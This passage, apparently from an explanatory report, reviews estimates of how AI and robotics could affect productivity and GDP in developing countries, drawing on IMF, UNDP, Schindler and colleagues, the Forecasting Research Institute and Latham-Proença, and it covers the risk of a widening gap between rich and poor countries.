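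These estimates mostly concern AI that does mental work, so they suggest that poor countries would fall slightly behind even if robots never arrived. The productivity gains in them are far too small to show whether poor countries could specialise in physical work once mental work was almost free. Cerutti and colleagues also cite research by Cristian Alonso and others which found that better robots could reduce GDP in developing countries, especially if they replaced unskilled workers. Some of the danger from robots arriving early would therefore exist even without explosive growth.

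Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% over a decade under current conditions. With much faster adoption, they estimate that productivity would rise by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%. Roughly four-fifths of the region's jobs have little exposure to today's AI, so fewer people would lose work and fewer firms would benefit. Electricity, internet access and skills account for much of the difference between the two cases, and would also help a country adopt robots.

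The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reports in *The Next Great Divergence* that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. Two in three people use AI in some rich countries, but only about one in 20 do in many low-income ones. The UNDP warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that gaps between countries could widen again after a long period of narrowing.

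The IMF and Latham-Proença disagree much less about whether poor countries would adopt AI late than about how much late adoption would cost. Forecasters are closer to the IMF. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and skilled forecasters. In its scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050, and economists expected less. Latham-Proença replies that these forecasts don't assume full automation. His 18% figure shows what a lag could cost if machines took over nearly all work, but it isn't evidence that they will.
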